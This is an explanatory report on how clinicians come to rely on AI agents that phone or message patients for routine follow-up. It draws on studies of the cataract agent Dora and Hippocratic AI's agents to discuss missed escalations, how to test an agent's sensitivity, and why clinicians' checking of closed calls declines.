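# Clinician reliance on AI agents for routine patient follow-up

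## What follow-up agents do and what it means to rely on them

A follow-up agent is an AI system that contacts patients or answers them between visits and decides what happens next within limits set by the clinic. It might phone a patient a week after an operation, ask about pain and fever, and end the call or pass the patient to a nurse. Hospital staff made such calls long before hospitals had agents. The quasi-randomised trial *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization* reports strong evidence that phoning patients after discharge works, but people made the calls in that trial, so it doesn't show whether calls made by an agent work too.

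A follow-up agent differs from the general-purpose chatbots that patients consult on their own, even when both run the same underlying model. Sidiropoulou, da Ponte and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care*, distinguish the two by deployment and accountability: a healthcare organisation has selected or configured the agent for a defined use and arranged oversight and a way to reach a human.

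### One call, from the list to the nurse

Follow-up after cataract surgery is an obvious place to start automating because the operation is very common and recovery is predictable. Dora, a British voice agent built to call patients four weeks after the operation, has conducted over 60,000 NHS appointments, according to Moorfields Eye Hospital's *AI Trial Expands Patient Access with Multilingual Clinical Consultations*.

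A patient must be on a list before an agent can call her. *Evaluating a Large-Scale Multi-Center Outreach Program for Appointment Booking and Patient Engagement* describes how one hospital network built such lists for a team of human callers. The network drew names from the electronic health record and the scheduling system, with separate campaigns for patients just discharged, patients who had missed appointments and patients overdue for screening. An agent needs the same kind of data. If someone entered a patient's operation under the wrong code, the search may not return her name. She then gets no call, and no later step in the process can correct the omission.

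When the agent calls, often nobody answers. In a trial among heart patients, *Artificial intelligence–enhanced management system for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease*, 2,720 of 5,498 AI voice calls (49.5%) connected. The rate can be much lower. Hippocratic AI, which sells voice agents to hospitals, counts 17% as an improvement for outreach at Advocate Health, a large American non-profit health system (Becker's Healthcare and Hippocratic AI, *Healthcare's Age of Abundance*, 2026).

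*Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* (Wanten, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes the order of a call from the Dutch version of Dora: greeting, identity check, symptom questions, the patient's own questions, the decision, a question about how she found the service, and the close.

Almost everything in that sequence depends on turning her voice into text, and short answers are harder to transcribe than long ones. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), Hippocratic AI's own account of its system, gives "no" transcribed as "now" and "five" as "fine" as typical confusions. It also cites earlier work in which a commercial speech recogniser had a word error rate of 86% on patients' utterances of under five words, against 37% on long ones. The company added a second check on one-word answers, and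 in its own recordings the error rate on them fell from 2.4% to 0.2%. Background television also caused a failure rate of 25% until the company built a filter. A better language model does not help much if the transcript is wrong, and Mukherjee and colleagues argue that many apparent errors of reasoning start at this stage.

Dora asks about redness, pain, reduced vision, flashing lights and floaters (specks that drift across the field of view). A classifier matches each answer to a category, such as "red eye", and assigns a confidence score. If the score is below a threshold, Dora asks the patient to repeat or rephrase the answer, up to twice. But Wanten and colleagues describe two patients who mentioned floaters the first time, which the system failed to capture. When Dora asked again, both said they had none, and the system kept that wrong answer. Perhaps they took the repeated question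 as a hint to change their answer.

Dora classifies each symptom as absent, present but not clinically significant, present and significant, or inconclusive. If information is missing, or the patient asks something Dora cannot answer, it marks the whole call as "potential clinical concerns" and recommends that a clinician review it. This is safer but creates more work for staff. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (Sevgi, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes the version planned for a ten-language trial, in which a large language model will hold the conversation while a fixed algorithm still produces the "Pass" or "Fail". A fixed algorithm is easy to inspect, but it can pass a patient who has floaters if the conversation does not pick them up.

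In an *escalation*, the agent hands the patient to a human clinician. A *closed call* is a contact that the agent ends without an escalation, and normally no clinician looks at it.

The agent leaves a record, which can be wrong even when the conversation went well. Mukherjee and colleagues report that the software can mishear names, dates and drug names, or attach an answer to the wrong question when a long call wanders. Their system reads high-stakes values back to the patient and stores only what the patient confirms. Human reviewers who rechecked a sample of 2.5% of calls in late 2025 still had to correct at least one field in roughly one call in 200. That rate is low, but a doctor who opens the chart a month later will probably read the record without listening to the call.

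If the agent escalates, a nurse takes over and becomes the first clinician to exercise any judgement about the patient since she went home. Hippocratic AI distinguishes calls that need an immediate transfer from calls that a human should review within 24 hours. At hospitals run by Universal Health Services (2025), an American chain, the nurse may get a message that the patient wants a call back about a particular question. The nurse reads the report, phones the patient, asks her own questions and decides whether to reassure her or bring her in.

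### The work that clinics now hand over

The cataract call covers one organ and a handful of symptoms, but discharge calls cover more. The agents at Universal Health Services go over discharge and medication instructions, ask about new or worsening symptoms and take the patient's questions, whatever the patient was in hospital for. In chronic disease, agents contact patients repeatedly. Advocate Health uses agents for high blood pressure, and Mukherjee and colleagues report on AI welcome calls to 5,590 older adults whose kidney clinics monitor their blood pressure at home. Clinics also use AI to draft replies to patients' written messages. AI has begun to handle prescription renewals too. In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) point to a programme in Utah that allows AI models to refill medicines.

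At WellSpan Health in Pennsylvania, an agent named Ana manages more than 160,000 patient calls a month, including appointment booking as well as follow-up, according to Fierce Healthcare's *WellSpan Health, Hippocratic AI ink 'multi-year' partnership*. Duke Cancer Institute is extending a voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its North Carolina sites, as Hughes reported in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (2026). Vendors' totals need careful reading because an interaction is not the same as a call. Hippocratic AI advertises 180 million patient "interactions". A few months earlier, Mukherjee and colleagues reported 115 million interactions and "more than 10 million" calls.

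Amazon has entered the same market. On 17 November 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced that Amazon Connect Health can now manage incoming calls by itself. Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, gives the example of a patient who books an appointment, requests a refill and asks about parking in one conversation. Hospitals tell the company that up to 60% of patient calls concern such routine matters. Temple Health in Philadelphia has used the product since June to verify callers' identities on thousands of calls each week, and is now adding prescriptions. AWS's *Amazon Connect Health* states that requests involving controlled substances and medication consultations always go to a pharmacist, and that staff receive the context of calls transferred to them.

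AWS also says that its agents give no clinical advice and that urgent calls go to staff. But the agents still have to do triage, because a routine call can become a clinical one. If a man rings for more blood-pressure tablets and mentions that he gets dizzy when he stands up, the agent has to recognise that the dizziness makes it a clinical call.

How much a clinician sees depends on the task. A doctor can read a drafted message before it goes out, which is *prior review*, but this is impossible for a live phone conversation. Poursoltan and colleagues use patient-facing conversation as their standard example of a set-up where no member of the clinical team is present in each exchange. Clinicians must then rely on escalation and *retrospective review*, which happens after the agent's words have taken effect.

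### Trust, reliance and two ways of going wrong

*Reliance* means acting on the agent's output, or on its silence, without checking it. A nurse relies on the output when deciding not to phone a man recovering from a hernia repair because the agent reported "no clinical concerns". Reliance on silence is easier to overlook. It occurs, for example, when a nurse receives no escalations on Tuesday and concludes that Monday's surgical patients are all fine.

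Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and a clinician can have one without the other. A nurse with forty patients waiting may doubt the agent but rely on it anyway. Another may trust it and still check every report because the clinic's policy requires it.

*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the agent is for the task and patients at hand. Suppose an agent does well on cataract calls but poorly on calls to people just home with heart failure, who may be breathless and answer in single words. A nurse with calibrated trust accepts the cataract calls the agent has closed and phones the heart failure patients herself. Trusting the agent equally on both kinds of call would be miscalibrated for one group or the other. Managers cannot tell from clinicians' behaviour whether their trust is calibrated. Poursoltan and colleagues note that clinicians who closely agree with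 a model may be relying on it appropriately or too much, and that a draft with few edits may have been accurate or may not have been checked carefully enough.

*Automation bias* is accepting a machine's wrong output, or failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. Suppose the agent's report lists the hernia patient's pain as "none", but his daughter has left a voicemail saying the pain kept him up all night. A nurse who accepts the report despite the voicemail shows the first form. A family doctor who sees him a few days later shows the second if, because she finds no flag in the chart, she skips a question about the wound that she would otherwise have asked.

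*Complacency* is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, usually after a long run without visible failures. A nurse who listens to twenty closed calls a week in January, finds nothing wrong, and listens to only two a week by June may well have become complacent. Complacency is a pattern of checking, whereas automation bias shows in a specific decision about a patient, so a clinician can be complacent for months in which the agent makes no mistakes.

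Whether two calls a week is too few depends on the error rate, which the nurse cannot learn from ordinary work at the clinic.

### Why closed calls matter most

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a clinic makes 10,000 follow-up calls a year, each to a different patient. For simplicity, every patient answers. Of these patients, 300 need a clinician.

| | Needs a clinician | Does not need one | Total |
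|---|---|---|---|
| Agent escalates | 285 | 970 (false escalations) | 1,255 |
| Agent closes the call | 15 (missed escalations) | 8,730 | 8,745 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

An agent makes a *false escalation* when it escalates a patient who doesn't need a clinician, and a *missed escalation* when it closes a call with a patient who does. This agent escalates 95% of the patients who need a clinician. About 1 in 583 of the calls it closes is a missed escalation.

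The nurse receives about 24 escalations each week, and five or six of them are for patients who need attention. The rest take up time, but the nurse learns within minutes of phoning that the patient is healthy and the agent was overcautious. The agent misses an escalation on average once every three and a half weeks, and that call looks the same as the other closed calls, with a polite ending and no concerns on record. This is a *silent failure*, which produces no alarm, complaint or visible gap at the time. Some of the fifteen patients missed in a year will ring back or turn up in an emergency department, possibly at another hospital, but even then somebody has to connect this with a call that the agent closed weeks before.

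Listening to every call is impractical. The BBC's *AI assistant eases NHS pressure in cataract care* puts a Dora call at about eight minutes. At that length, listening to the invented clinic's closed calls would take some 1,166 hours a year, much of the time the agent was meant to save.

Real systems may close an even larger share. Mukherjee and colleagues report that Hippocratic AI's agents escalated 0.77% of connected calls in August 2025, down from 3.4% in June. The invented clinic's 12.6% is far higher, though many of the company's calls are not symptom checks. Mukherjee and colleagues present the drop as fewer unnecessary transfers, and they may be right, since they also report fewer escalation errors over the same change of system. But the escalation rate would also fall if the agent missed more patients who needed escalation. Someone has to examine calls that the agent did not escalate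 to find out which explanation is correct.

The review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* describes an outpatient trial in which patients talked to an audio chatbot and a nurse stepped in whenever the system detected uncertainty. Reviewers later identified 40 responses that were uncertain or potentially harmful, of which the system had flagged 34. Nurses relying only on the alerts would not have known about the other six. Sidiropoulou and colleagues make a related point about consumer chatbots, that the most consequential results may be things that don't happen, such as a call the patient never makes.

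The imbalance also affects how a clinic adjusts its agent. Staff have to handle all 970 false escalations, so they will reasonably ask for fewer. Suppose the clinic raises the threshold for escalation, which halves false escalations to 485 but doubles missed escalations to 30. The nurse's weekly load drops from 24 patients to about 15. Everyone notices that improvement, but the 15 additional patients who needed a clinician appear in the record as closed calls.

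## Testing what the agent misses before anyone relies on it

The invented clinic would not find its 15 missed escalations by reading its own records. A real clinic has to look for such misses deliberately, and the best time is before the agent goes live, while a nurse or doctor still contacts every patient.

In the basic test, the agent phones patients as it would in normal service while usual care continues. A clinician judges each patient without seeing the agent's decision, because someone who knows that the agent found "no concerns" may simply agree. The clinic then compares the two sets of decisions and counts the missed and false escalations.

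*Sensitivity* is the share of patients needing a clinician whom the agent escalates. *Specificity* is the share of the remaining patients whose calls it closes. The invented clinic's agent has a sensitivity of 95% (285 of 300) and a specificity of 90% (8,730 of 9,700). Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these two figures, because an agent that closed every call would be correct for 97% of this clinic's patients but would miss all 300 who needed a clinician.

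### The first Dora study

*Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant conducting telemedicine* (Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this kind on the first version of Dora, the cataract agent. Between September 2021 and January 2022, the researchers recruited 225 patients at two hospital trusts, in London (Imperial) and Oxford. Dora phoned them about four weeks after surgery, in addition to their hospital's usual follow-up. One of two ophthalmologists listened to each call live and could take over. Dora and the ophthalmologist separately decided which of five symptoms were clinically significant, and whether to discharge the patient or recommend a review.

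The ophthalmologists did not see Dora's decisions, which was an important precaution because both list Ufonia, the company that makes Dora, among their affiliations.

Twenty-three recruits dropped out of the study, 12 of them because they never answered the phone, and seven more calls ended early. That left 195 calls to compare.

| | Ophthalmologist: review | Ophthalmologist: discharge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
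| Dora: review | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| Dora: discharge | 4 | 113 | 117 |
| Total | 64 | 131 | 195 |

Dora's sensitivity was 93.75% (60 out of 64) and its specificity was 86% (113 out of 131). Most disagreements came from misheard or misunderstood answers, particularly mixed ones such as "no, yes". Dora did worst on vision problems, recognising only two-thirds of those the ophthalmologist considered significant. Meinert and colleagues suspect that the yes-or-no form of the question was the cause, because patients found it hard to describe a vague change in their sight with either answer.

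A clinician then called back the four patients Dora had missed, and none needed further review. Most of the 64 turned out to be fine. After the callbacks, clinicians wanted to see 23 of the 64 in person, all of whom Dora had escalated, and 21 of the 64 needed a change in their care.

### What a few dozen positive cases can establish

Only the 64 patients who needed review count towards sensitivity, so the estimate is imprecise. If Dora's true sensitivity, over many thousands of such patients, were only 84.8%, it would still catch 60 or more out of 64 by chance about one time in forty. If its true sensitivity were 98.3%, it would catch 60 or fewer equally often. These two values are the limits of the exact 95% confidence interval, which matches the one Meinert and colleagues report. At the invented clinic, the study's results are consistent with anything from about five missed patients a year,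 at 98.3% sensitivity, to about 46, at 84.8%.

A perfect score is weak evidence if it rests on few cases. When an agent catches every one of *n* patients, the lower limit of the exact 95% confidence interval is the *n*th root of 0.025. For the 23 patients whom clinicians wanted to see in person, the limit is 85%, so an agent that caught all 23 could still miss about one such patient in seven.

The same formula gives the size of the test needed. For the lower limit on sensitivity to reach 95%, the agent must correctly flag 72 out of 72 patients who need a clinician. For it to reach 99%, the agent must flag 368 out of 368. At the invented clinic, 3% of patients need a clinician, so the clinic would have to run about 2,400 calls alongside usual care to meet 72 such patients. Meeting 368 would take more than 12,000 calls, which is over a year's work. An agent with a true sensitivity of 99% would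 still fail the 72-patient test about half the time by missing at least one patient.

Nobody in the English study developed endophthalmitis (an infection inside the eye) or a retinal detachment, the rare emergencies for which a follow-up call matters most, so the study provides no evidence on whether Dora would catch them. Meinert and colleagues acknowledge the absence of these cases as a limitation.

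### Who counts as needing a clinician

So far, Dora has been judged against the opinion of one ophthalmologist who heard the same call. Meinert and colleagues also searched patients' records for the three months after surgery, and the results were less favorable. Of the 117 patients whom Dora would have discharged, 11 had an unexpected change in their care. The ophthalmologist had also wanted to discharge all 11.

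Imperial normally examines patients at four weeks, and its staff saw all 37 of the patients whom Dora would have discharged. Planned reviews led to an unexpected change for seven of them (19%). Oxford sends routine patients to a community optometrist instead, so its staff saw only 39 of the 80 whom Dora would have discharged. Planned reviews there led to an unexpected change for three of the 80 (4%). The patients may have differed too, but much of the gap probably reflects the share of these patients that each hospital examined, because a clinic that examines few of the patients whose calls the agent closed will find few misses.

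If we count everyone whose care changed, at least 32 patients needed a clinician (the 21 and the 11). Dora escalated 21 of them, about two-thirds, which is far below 94%. This count is harsh because most of the 11 had mild inflammation without symptoms, which eye doctors often leave untreated. But not every case was trivial. Wanten and colleagues reviewed ten of these patients in their paper on the Dutch version of Dora, and list three with swelling at the centre of the retina.

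Wanten and colleagues' study separates these yardsticks more clearly. Between July 2023 and April 2024 they enrolled patients at one hospital in Maastricht and analysed 105. Dora phoned each patient one and four weeks after surgery. Patients also received standard care, which was a phone call from a clinician at week 1 and a hospital visit at week 4. The clinicians who phoned in week 1 did not know what Dora had decided. Another clinician later listened to recordings of Dora's calls, also without seeing its decisions.

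In week 1, 87 patients had both a Dora call and a clinician's call. The clinicians found one patient who needed further care. Dora escalated that patient, so its sensitivity was 100%, with a confidence interval from 20.7% to 100%. With the exact method from the English study, the lower limit would be 2.5%. Dora also escalated 50 of the 86 patients who raised no concerns for the clinicians, so its specificity was only 42%.

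The clinician who listened to the recordings judged that week very differently, although the calls and most of the patients were the same. Going by the published percentages, this clinician would have flagged 44 of 100 calls, all of which Dora also escalated, and only 12 of Dora's escalations were false. A clinician on the phone can settle a doubt by asking how long the eye has been red, which someone listening to a recording cannot do. So if a clinic tests its agent against a clinician's review of recordings rather than nurses' own calls, the agent's sensitivity will seem to rest on many more positive cases, and it will seem to make far fewer false escalations.

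At week 4 the percentages imply that the clinician who reviewed the call recordings wanted a review for 31 of 98 patients, and that Dora had escalated 29 of them (94%, with a confidence interval of about 79% to 98%). But most of these patients also came to the hospital within a day of the call, and doctors there found four who needed an unexpected change in care although Dora had raised no concerns. Three had no symptoms, but a slit lamp (a microscope for the eye) showed inflammatory cells, and one of the three still had a fragment of the old lens in the eye. The fourth reported double vision, which came from the eye not involved in the recent surgery. The clinician had missed all four too. Wanten and colleagues don't give the total number of patients who needed a change at week 4, so a reader cannot calculate Dora's sensitivity against the examination.

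They conclude that Dora can replace the phone call at week 1 but not the hospital visit at week 4. The evidence is stronger for the week 4 conclusion, because the week 1 conclusion rests on a single patient who needed care. The late-2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care* calls the English Dora study part of the strongest clinical evidence on AI follow-up after cataract surgery, but concludes only that the results justify further prospective evaluation.

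### Problems and patients outside the test

A recording contains only what the agent asked about. If a script covers five eye symptoms and a patient has stopped taking her blood thinner, she may never mention it, and a clinician who listens to the call will miss it too and agree fully with the agent. Some patients in the English study noticed this problem, and one told Meinert and colleagues that closed questions "will only get a certain answer". To find such gaps, a nurse has to make a separate call with her own questions, or someone has to examine the patient.

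Both studies also left out the patients for whom a voice agent is least likely to work well. Meinert and colleagues excluded patients with hearing impairment or cognitive difficulties and those who did not speak fluent English. Wanten and colleagues had similar rules, with Dutch as the required language. Of the 767 eligible patients in England, 225 took part, and those who dislike talking to machines probably declined more often. Both English hospitals are in the south, so the study is unlikely to have covered the range of British accents. Even within this favourable group, Dora failed to get a usable answer more often than the ophthalmologist listening to the same words.

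Speech recognition makes different errors in other languages. Mukherjee and colleagues mention the Spanish "sí" being transcribed as the letter "C", and report that general-purpose Arabic speech recognition often gets more than 30% of words wrong when patients name their medicines. Sevgi and colleagues asked seven Turkish speakers in London what they would want from Dora, and the answers included tolerance for regional dialects, which a test of sensitivity in English cannot measure.

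A fair test counts every patient who was due a call, including those who hang up. Mukherjee and colleagues report that an agent at WellSpan Health tried to reach 11,000 patients with normal mammogram results. It connected with 5,019 and completed a full conversation with 2,734, a quarter of the total. Many people may reasonably hang up once they hear that their result is normal. But suppose the invented clinic's patients all answered, then dropped out at the same rate as the WellSpan patients who answered, and those who hung up were as likely to need a clinician as the rest. The agent would complete calls with about 163 of the 300 patients who need a clinician and escalate about 155. Its sensitivity on completed calls would still be 95%, but the clinic would learn of just over half the patients who needed help unless somebody phoned the others.

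### Clinicians playing patients

Role-play can make up for the shortage of positive cases, because a tester can pretend to have a detached retina as often as needed. Wanten and colleagues did this on a small scale before their trial, when a bilingual clinician acted out 12 scenarios in Dutch and English. Dora handled floaters correctly in all of them. Among real patients in week 1, it missed two of the six who had new floaters, because they changed their answer when Dora repeated the question. The clinician had followed a strict script and so had no reason to change an answer.

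Hippocratic AI has used role-play on a far larger scale to test Polaris, the system behind its voice agents. Polaris uses supervisor models to check its main model. Mukherjee and colleagues, who work for the company, describe 306,965 test interactions with 6,527 licensed American clinicians, nearly all of them nurses. The clinicians posed as patients and flagged anything that seemed unsafe. The company's nurses reviewed the flagged concerns and graded their severity, and physicians decided the difficult cases. Over four versions of the system, the share of correct advice rose from about 80% to 99.58%, and advice that risked severe harm fell from 0.33% to zero.

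The confidence interval around 99.58% spans only a tenth of a percentage point. But the figure is based on how often clinicians and reviewers found fault with the agent's advice across all kinds of interaction, so it doesn't measure sensitivity. The invented clinic's agent misses one in twenty of the patients who need a clinician, yet 99.85% of its calls are free of a missed escalation. The interval also accounts only for chance. In *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, 2025), the company's chief medical officer reports 96.79% correct advice for the first Polaris version, while Mukherjee and colleagues report 93.23%. The scoring rules or the selection of calls may have changed in between, but the difference is far larger than the interval would suggest.

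This matters because of what the company concludes from the test. Bhimani writes that the framework allows over 95% of patient calls to run "on auto-pilot". Testing has continued, and Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* now reports more than 725,000 test calls.

Nurses who test an agent by playing patients are good at finding wrong statements about medicines or a failure to react to chest pain. They know what the pretend patient has, so they notice when the agent misses it. But they also know which symptoms matter and how to describe them. A nurse playing a patient with heart failure will probably say that she gets breathless lying flat, whereas a real patient may say that he has been sleeping in his armchair because it's comfortable. Testers also don't hang up halfway through or leave out something embarrassing. *Evaluating a Medical-Grade Voice AI for Patient and Caregiver Guidance* has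 the same limitation, although nearly 1,000 nurses played patients or caregivers in more than 20,000 interactions.

In a randomised trial that the University of Oxford (2026) announced in February, nearly 1,300 people worked through medical scenarios written by doctors, some with the help of a language model. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. The models' medical knowledge was plainly not what limited the result. However, the participants were consulting a chatbot, and a follow-up agent that asks its own questions may draw out more information.

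Some developers have replaced the human actors with AI. *MATRIX* (2025) presents a framework in which one AI plays the patient and another judges whether the agent handled the conversation safely, and it checks the judge against clinicians' ratings. The framework starts from a list of hazards and the behaviour expected in each, so a clinic could use something similar to test hundreds of awkward variations overnight. Simulated patients can show that an agent fails in a given situation, but not how often real patients get into it.

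Hippocratic AI also tests escalation separately, on written transcripts. The company's *Benchmarking Polaris 5.0* reports that three nurses labelled each of 3,400 call transcripts, a senior clinician settled disagreements, and the system detected escalations correctly 99.75% of the time. Three judges per call is better than the single ophthalmologist in the Dora studies. But the 99.75% looks like overall accuracy, because its confidence interval (99.54% to 99.87%) is about as narrow as one would expect if it were calculated from all 3,400 transcripts. If only a minority of the transcripts called for escalation, sensitivity could be noticeably lower. A test on transcripts also doesn't cover errors in speech recognition or in the agent's choice of questions.

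### Rating written replies

Agents that answer patients' messages need a different test, since there is no call to listen to. In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap*, Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) evaluated Healink, which drafts replies to patients' questions after a visit and checks them against the patient's prescriptions. They took 85 real text questions, mostly in paediatrics, from a Chinese clinic group, along with the replies its physicians had sent. Sixteen physicians then scored these replies and those from four versions of Healink without knowing the source of each, giving up to three points for accuracy and three for completeness.

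The four Healink versions averaged between 4.62 and 4.93 out of six, and the physicians averaged 4.33. Most of the difference was in completeness. Guan and colleagues note that the physicians were handling 40 to 60 inquiries per shift and kept their answers short, while software isn't under the same pressure to leave out a warning sign or a side effect.

The study compares Healink with ordinary care on an ordinary working day rather than with an ideal answer, which is a real strength. But the scores are noisy. In about a quarter of cases, the reviewers' scores differed from a reference score by more than one point, while the gap between the best version of Healink and the physicians was 0.6 points. An average of 4.93 would also barely change if one reply in 85 told a parent to wait until morning with a child who needed an ambulance.

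The design also starts with a question that a patient has already typed, so it can show whether the answer reads well to a physician, but not whether the patient understood it, left out an important symptom or got better. Healink has a component meant to intercept emergencies, and a clinic would want to know what share of emergencies it catches, which scores for accuracy and completeness don't measure. Guan and colleagues also had a language model score replies on a larger set of 400 cases, and its ranking of the Healink versions differed from the physicians' ranking. A clinic that uses automatic scoring should therefore have clinicians score some of the same replies.

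### How often nurses miss the same problems

Suppose an agent misses 6% of the patients who need a clinician. To tell whether that is better or worse than the nurse it replaces, a clinic needs to know the nurse's miss rate on the same kind of call.

Mukherjee and colleagues report that human clinicians give correct advice 81.16% of the time, against 99.90% for Polaris 4.0. Another 14.72% of the clinicians' advice was incorrect but harmless, and 4.12% carried a risk of minor harm. If nurses make mistakes in nearly a fifth of cases, demanding perfection from an agent could leave patients worse off. But the figure comes from the company that sells the agent, and it measures the accuracy of advice, not how often a nurse ends a call with a patient who should have seen a doctor. It also depends heavily on what counts as incorrect, since most of the errors were harmless.

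The Dora studies answer this more directly for one kind of call, though only with small numbers. The clinicians missed the same 11 patients as Dora in England and the same four in the Netherlands, where the clinician who had phoned in week 1 had also missed the fourth patient's visual problem. So a phone call seems to be a poor way to find complications that cause no symptoms, whether Dora or a clinician makes it. These were doctors or other clinicians listening to Dora's questions in a research study, and a busy nurse asking her own questions might do better or worse.

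A clinic can measure this itself with little extra work, because its nurses are already phoning the patients during the trial period. If a second clinician assesses a sample of these patients in person or reviews their records some weeks later, without knowing what the nurse or the agent found, the clinic can count the nurses' misses as well as the agent's. The sample has to include patients about whom neither the nurse nor the agent raised a concern, because leaving them out would hide the problems that both missed and make both look better than they are.

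### Putting a local test together

Few published studies come close to this kind of testing. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a November 2026 scoping review, found 13 reports on systems that met its full definition of an agent, and only two of those reports evaluated a live workflow between nurses and AI. A clinic introducing an agent will therefore have to produce some of the evidence itself.

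A care provider should define "needs a clinician" in writing before the first call, because the Dutch results for week 1 changed from 44 patients to one depending on the criterion used. For common problems, it can run the agent alongside its nurses and report the number of positive cases next to every sensitivity. For emergencies too rare to turn up in a few thousand calls, staged calls are the only practical option. Friends and relatives of staff, with different accents and a television on in the background, would play patients more realistically than nurses, provided that they are told only how the patient feels, not the diagnosis.

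The result applies only to the version that the clinic tested. Meinert and colleagues froze Dora's algorithm during their study, and Ufonia has since changed it, including how it handles the troublesome vision question. The 93.75% from 2021–22 (60 of 64 patients) was measured on different software from the language-model version planned for the ten-language trial. The new version might well catch a larger share of patients, but a clinic that adopts it needs to measure that share again.

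## How clinicians come to trust a follow-up agent

A local test measures the sensitivity of a clinic's agent, but the nurses who work with the agent may never see the result. They base their opinion of it on what the vendor promised, what colleagues think and what happens on their own shifts.

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine, and many of the review's examples come from transport and industry. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See argue that trust takes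 the place of supervision where people cannot practically watch the work. This applies to a clinic that would need 1,166 hours a year to listen to its closed calls.

### What the trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information people base trust on into performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Nurses learn about a follow-up agent's performance almost entirely from the cases it escalates.

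Clinicians who know how a tool works can recognise a bad claim about it before it has a track record. In 2023 UC Davis Health in California introduced the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, in a bone marrow transplant unit. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that nurses there heard it could help detect haemorrhagic strokes early. Melissa Beebe, one of the nurses, objected that those measurements change late in a stroke and that the sensor does not record early signs such as slurred speech. The hospital dropped the device after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. A nurse can judge a follow-up agent the same way if someone tells her which questions it asks. Once she knows that the cataract script covers only eye symptoms, she won't take a closed call as evidence about anything else.

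Clinicians' beliefs about an agent's purpose are often more about the employer or the vendor than the software. Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reports that Hippocratic AI advertised its assistants at $9 an hour, against about $40 for a registered nurse, and later dropped the comparison. Its chief executive now refuses to call an agent a nurse, according to NEJM AI's *Hippocratic AI's Munjal Shah on Building Safe AI*. A nurse who remembers the $9 price will probably assume that the agent is there to replace her. In a nurses' union survey covered by Advisory Board (2024), 60% of respondents did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. They may be right, but they can't tell much from an employer's motives about how many heart failure patients an agent misses.

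Trust can also be high before anyone has seen the system work. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with high faith in it. The system may then perform worse than its users expected. *Safety and Acceptability of a Natural Language Artificial Intelligence Assistant*, a 2021 proposal for studying Dora, used preliminary company research to predict that Dora would cut the number of patients needing a clinician's follow-up by about 80%. Dora would have discharged 60% of patients in the English trial, and Wanten and colleagues report that it cleared only 41.4% one week after surgery in Maastricht. A nurse who had expected 80% might well decide that the agent was poor, although the difference consists of extra escalations and doesn't measure how many problems the agent missed.

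The agent's voice probably matters too, since people tend to attribute intentions to machines that talk. Mount Sinai in New York uses an agent called Sofiya to phone patients before stenting procedures. It has a "soft-spoken, calming" voice, and promotional cutouts show it as a woman in scrubs. Lee and See point out that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role. Staff may trust an agent that sounds like a nurse in the same way, even though it has no nursing training or licence.

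### Why checking declines

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. In a clinic, escalated patients and a ringing phone compete with checking the calls the agent has closed, and nobody complains if that checking waits.

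Checking is harder to sustain when failures are rare. Suppose a nurse at the invented clinic spends two hours and forty minutes a week listening to 20 closed calls. Even if she recognises every missed escalation she hears, she will find one about every 29 weeks on average, and there is a 41% chance that she finds none in half a year. If she then cuts down to two calls a week, the average wait rises to more than five years.

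"Complacent" may not be the right word for her. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that over-reliance often looks like complacency but may instead come from how people make decisions under uncertainty, which varies with the case, the person's skill and the design of the tool. This nurse has listened to calls for half a year and found nothing wrong, while other patients waited for her. If she is making a mistake, it is treating 520 clean calls as strong evidence about an agent that fails once in 583 calls.

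Having the most sceptical staff check the agent's work may not help either. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, against 18.7% for those who scored low. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, but call for more research.

### What a year of work teaches a nurse

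If ten nurses share the invented clinic's patients equally, each has 1.5 missed escalations a year. Suppose the clinic traces one miss in five back to the call. Each nurse then learns of an average of 0.3 misses a year among her own patients, and about three nurses in four hear of none that year. If the agent missed twice as many patients, more than half of the nurses would still hear of none. A nurse who hears of no misses in a year therefore learns very little about which of the two agents she has.

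Over the same year, she phones about 97 patients whom the agent escalated for no good reason. About 77% of its escalations are false alarms, so she usually finds the agent wrong when she checks one. She almost never finds it wrong when it closes a call.

Nurses say false alarms make hospital alerts harder to trust. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives, and that colleagues have trouble trusting them. Hospital policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate each alert, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser says it rigorously tests and continuously monitors these systems.

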